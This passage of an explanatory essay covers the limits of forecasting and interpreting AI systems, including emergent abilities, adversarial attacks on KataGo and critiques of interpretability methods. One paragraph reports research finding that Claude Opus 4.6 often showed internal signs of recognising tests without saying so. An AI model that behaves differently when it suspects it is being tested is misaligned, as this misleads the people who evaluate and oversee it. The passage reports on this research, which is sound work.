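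They were right about the measures, but an answer with most of its digits right is no use to someone who needs a correct total. Some jumps also remain under a smoother measure. Nanda's network for modular addition improved suddenly on unseen pairs even when measured by its loss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (Zhengxiao Du and colleagues, 2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until a model's loss fell below a certain level, even with measures that gave partial credit.

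OpenAI's report on GPT-4 (2023) shows that some aspects of a model's performance are easier to predict than others. The company accurately predicted the finished model's loss from training runs that used no more than a ten-thousandth of the computation. It also used smaller runs to predict the model's success on a set of programming problems. But on one test of judging whether a past bet had been wise, larger models had previously done worse than smaller ones, and GPT-4 reversed the trend.

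Multiplying per-step accuracies to estimate success on a whole task also needs care when models work as agents. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha et al., 2025) found that models made more mistakes when the text they were working from contained their earlier mistakes, so the steps weren't independent. Models trained to reason before answering largely avoided this problem. Agents can also check their work. If a model gets 95% of steps right and repairs four-fifths of its errors, its effective accuracy is 99%, and its success rate on ten steps rises from 60% to 90% with no change in its loss.

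By 2026, even counting the steps had become difficult because models were doing more of their work without writing it down. The calculation also assumes that the forecaster knows what the steps are. A child adds column by column, so is more likely to forget a carry in a longer sum, but a network that adds using several circles at once needn't fail in the same way. In mathematics, AI systems went from a minor Erdős problem to much more famous conjectures within a year. A curve of total prediction error may have suggested that the models would improve, but it couldn't have shown which conjecture they would prove first.

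Tests can also mislead forecasters if a model behaves differently when the input looks like a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues searched translations of Claude Opus 4.6's activity for signs that the model recognised a test. On 10 of 16 sets of tests, more than 5% of the records contained such signs, and on seven of those ten the model never mentioned being tested. The signs appeared in 4% of records of ordinary programming work. When the researchers rewrote test questions to look more like real requests, the signs became less common or stayed equally common. These percentages depend on how many tokens the researchers sampled, so they are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often a model recognises one.

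### Testing a suspected procedure

When researchers suspect two possible procedures, they can test the system on an input where the two give different answers. The number 12 separates the rule "contains only the digits 3, 6 and 9" from divisibility by 3, and a cat with elephant skin separates shape from texture. Ordinary testing is an inefficient way to find such cases. If two procedures disagree on one input in 1,000, then 1,000 random tests have a 37% chance of including no disagreement at all:

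$$0.999^{1000} \approx 0.37.$$

A single well-chosen input can do better, but someone first has to think of both procedures.

Training an opponent can find failures that nobody has thought of. The attack that beat KataGo with rings proved that KataGo had a weakness, without relying on a theory of what it was. Failing to find a weakness is much weaker evidence that none exists, since a different attacker may still succeed. The search also needs a clear score, which Go has, but it is much harder to score automatically whether a system gives misleading advice.

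Causal interventions can test an explanation of what a network does, but even they can mislead. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes one way this can happen. Suppose a network has two internal numbers. The first is 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, but no later part of the network uses it. The second affects the answer but is 0 for both animals. A researcher takes the network's activity on a cat picture and copies it into the activity on a dog picture, but only along the diagonal between the two numbers. This adds 1 to each number, so the activity changes from (−1, 0) to (0, 1). Because the second number is no longer 0, the answer may change to "cat". The researcher could conclude that the network uses the diagonal to tell cats from dogs, although it never uses the second number for that.

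Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that this definition would also classify as illusions explanations that most people would accept, and that the cases found in practice came from how the critics had trained and evaluated their method. Whoever is right about the definition, the example suggests comparing the altered state with ordinary ones. Neither cats nor dogs ever produce the activity (0, 1), so this comparison would give a researcher reason for doubt.

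Another safeguard is to try the method on an untrained network. In 2009, researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found apparent brain activity related to the people's emotions. They had tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests, so some seemed to respond by chance. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, warn that probes, sparse autoencoders and even causal analyses can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend comparing every explanation with explicit alternatives and reporting how uncertain it is. In the study of look-ahead in Leela, the probe did far worse on a copy of the network with random weights.

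Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked their translations by editing them. While Claude was writing a couplet, the translation suggested that Claude was preparing to rhyme with "rabbit". They changed the text to refer to a mouse, converted both versions back into numbers and added the difference to Claude's activity. The edit changed the rhyme as intended about half the time. But the edited text contained the word "mouse", so the edit might simply have made that word more likely.

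A second experiment avoided this problem. Claude had to name an odd number, but its instructions implied that even numbers would earn a reward, and it usually named an even one. Claude gave odd answers more often when the researchers replaced "reward" with "penalty" in the translation than when they made a random change, even though the replacement didn't mention a number. The behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it in the public version of Claude.

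The researchers had more success with a fault in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. One question that got a Russian answer mentioned vodka, but the word did not seem to be the cause. The translations referred to Russian before "vodka" appeared, and Claude still answered in Russian when they replaced it with "champagne". They then suspected the training data, and found examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language.
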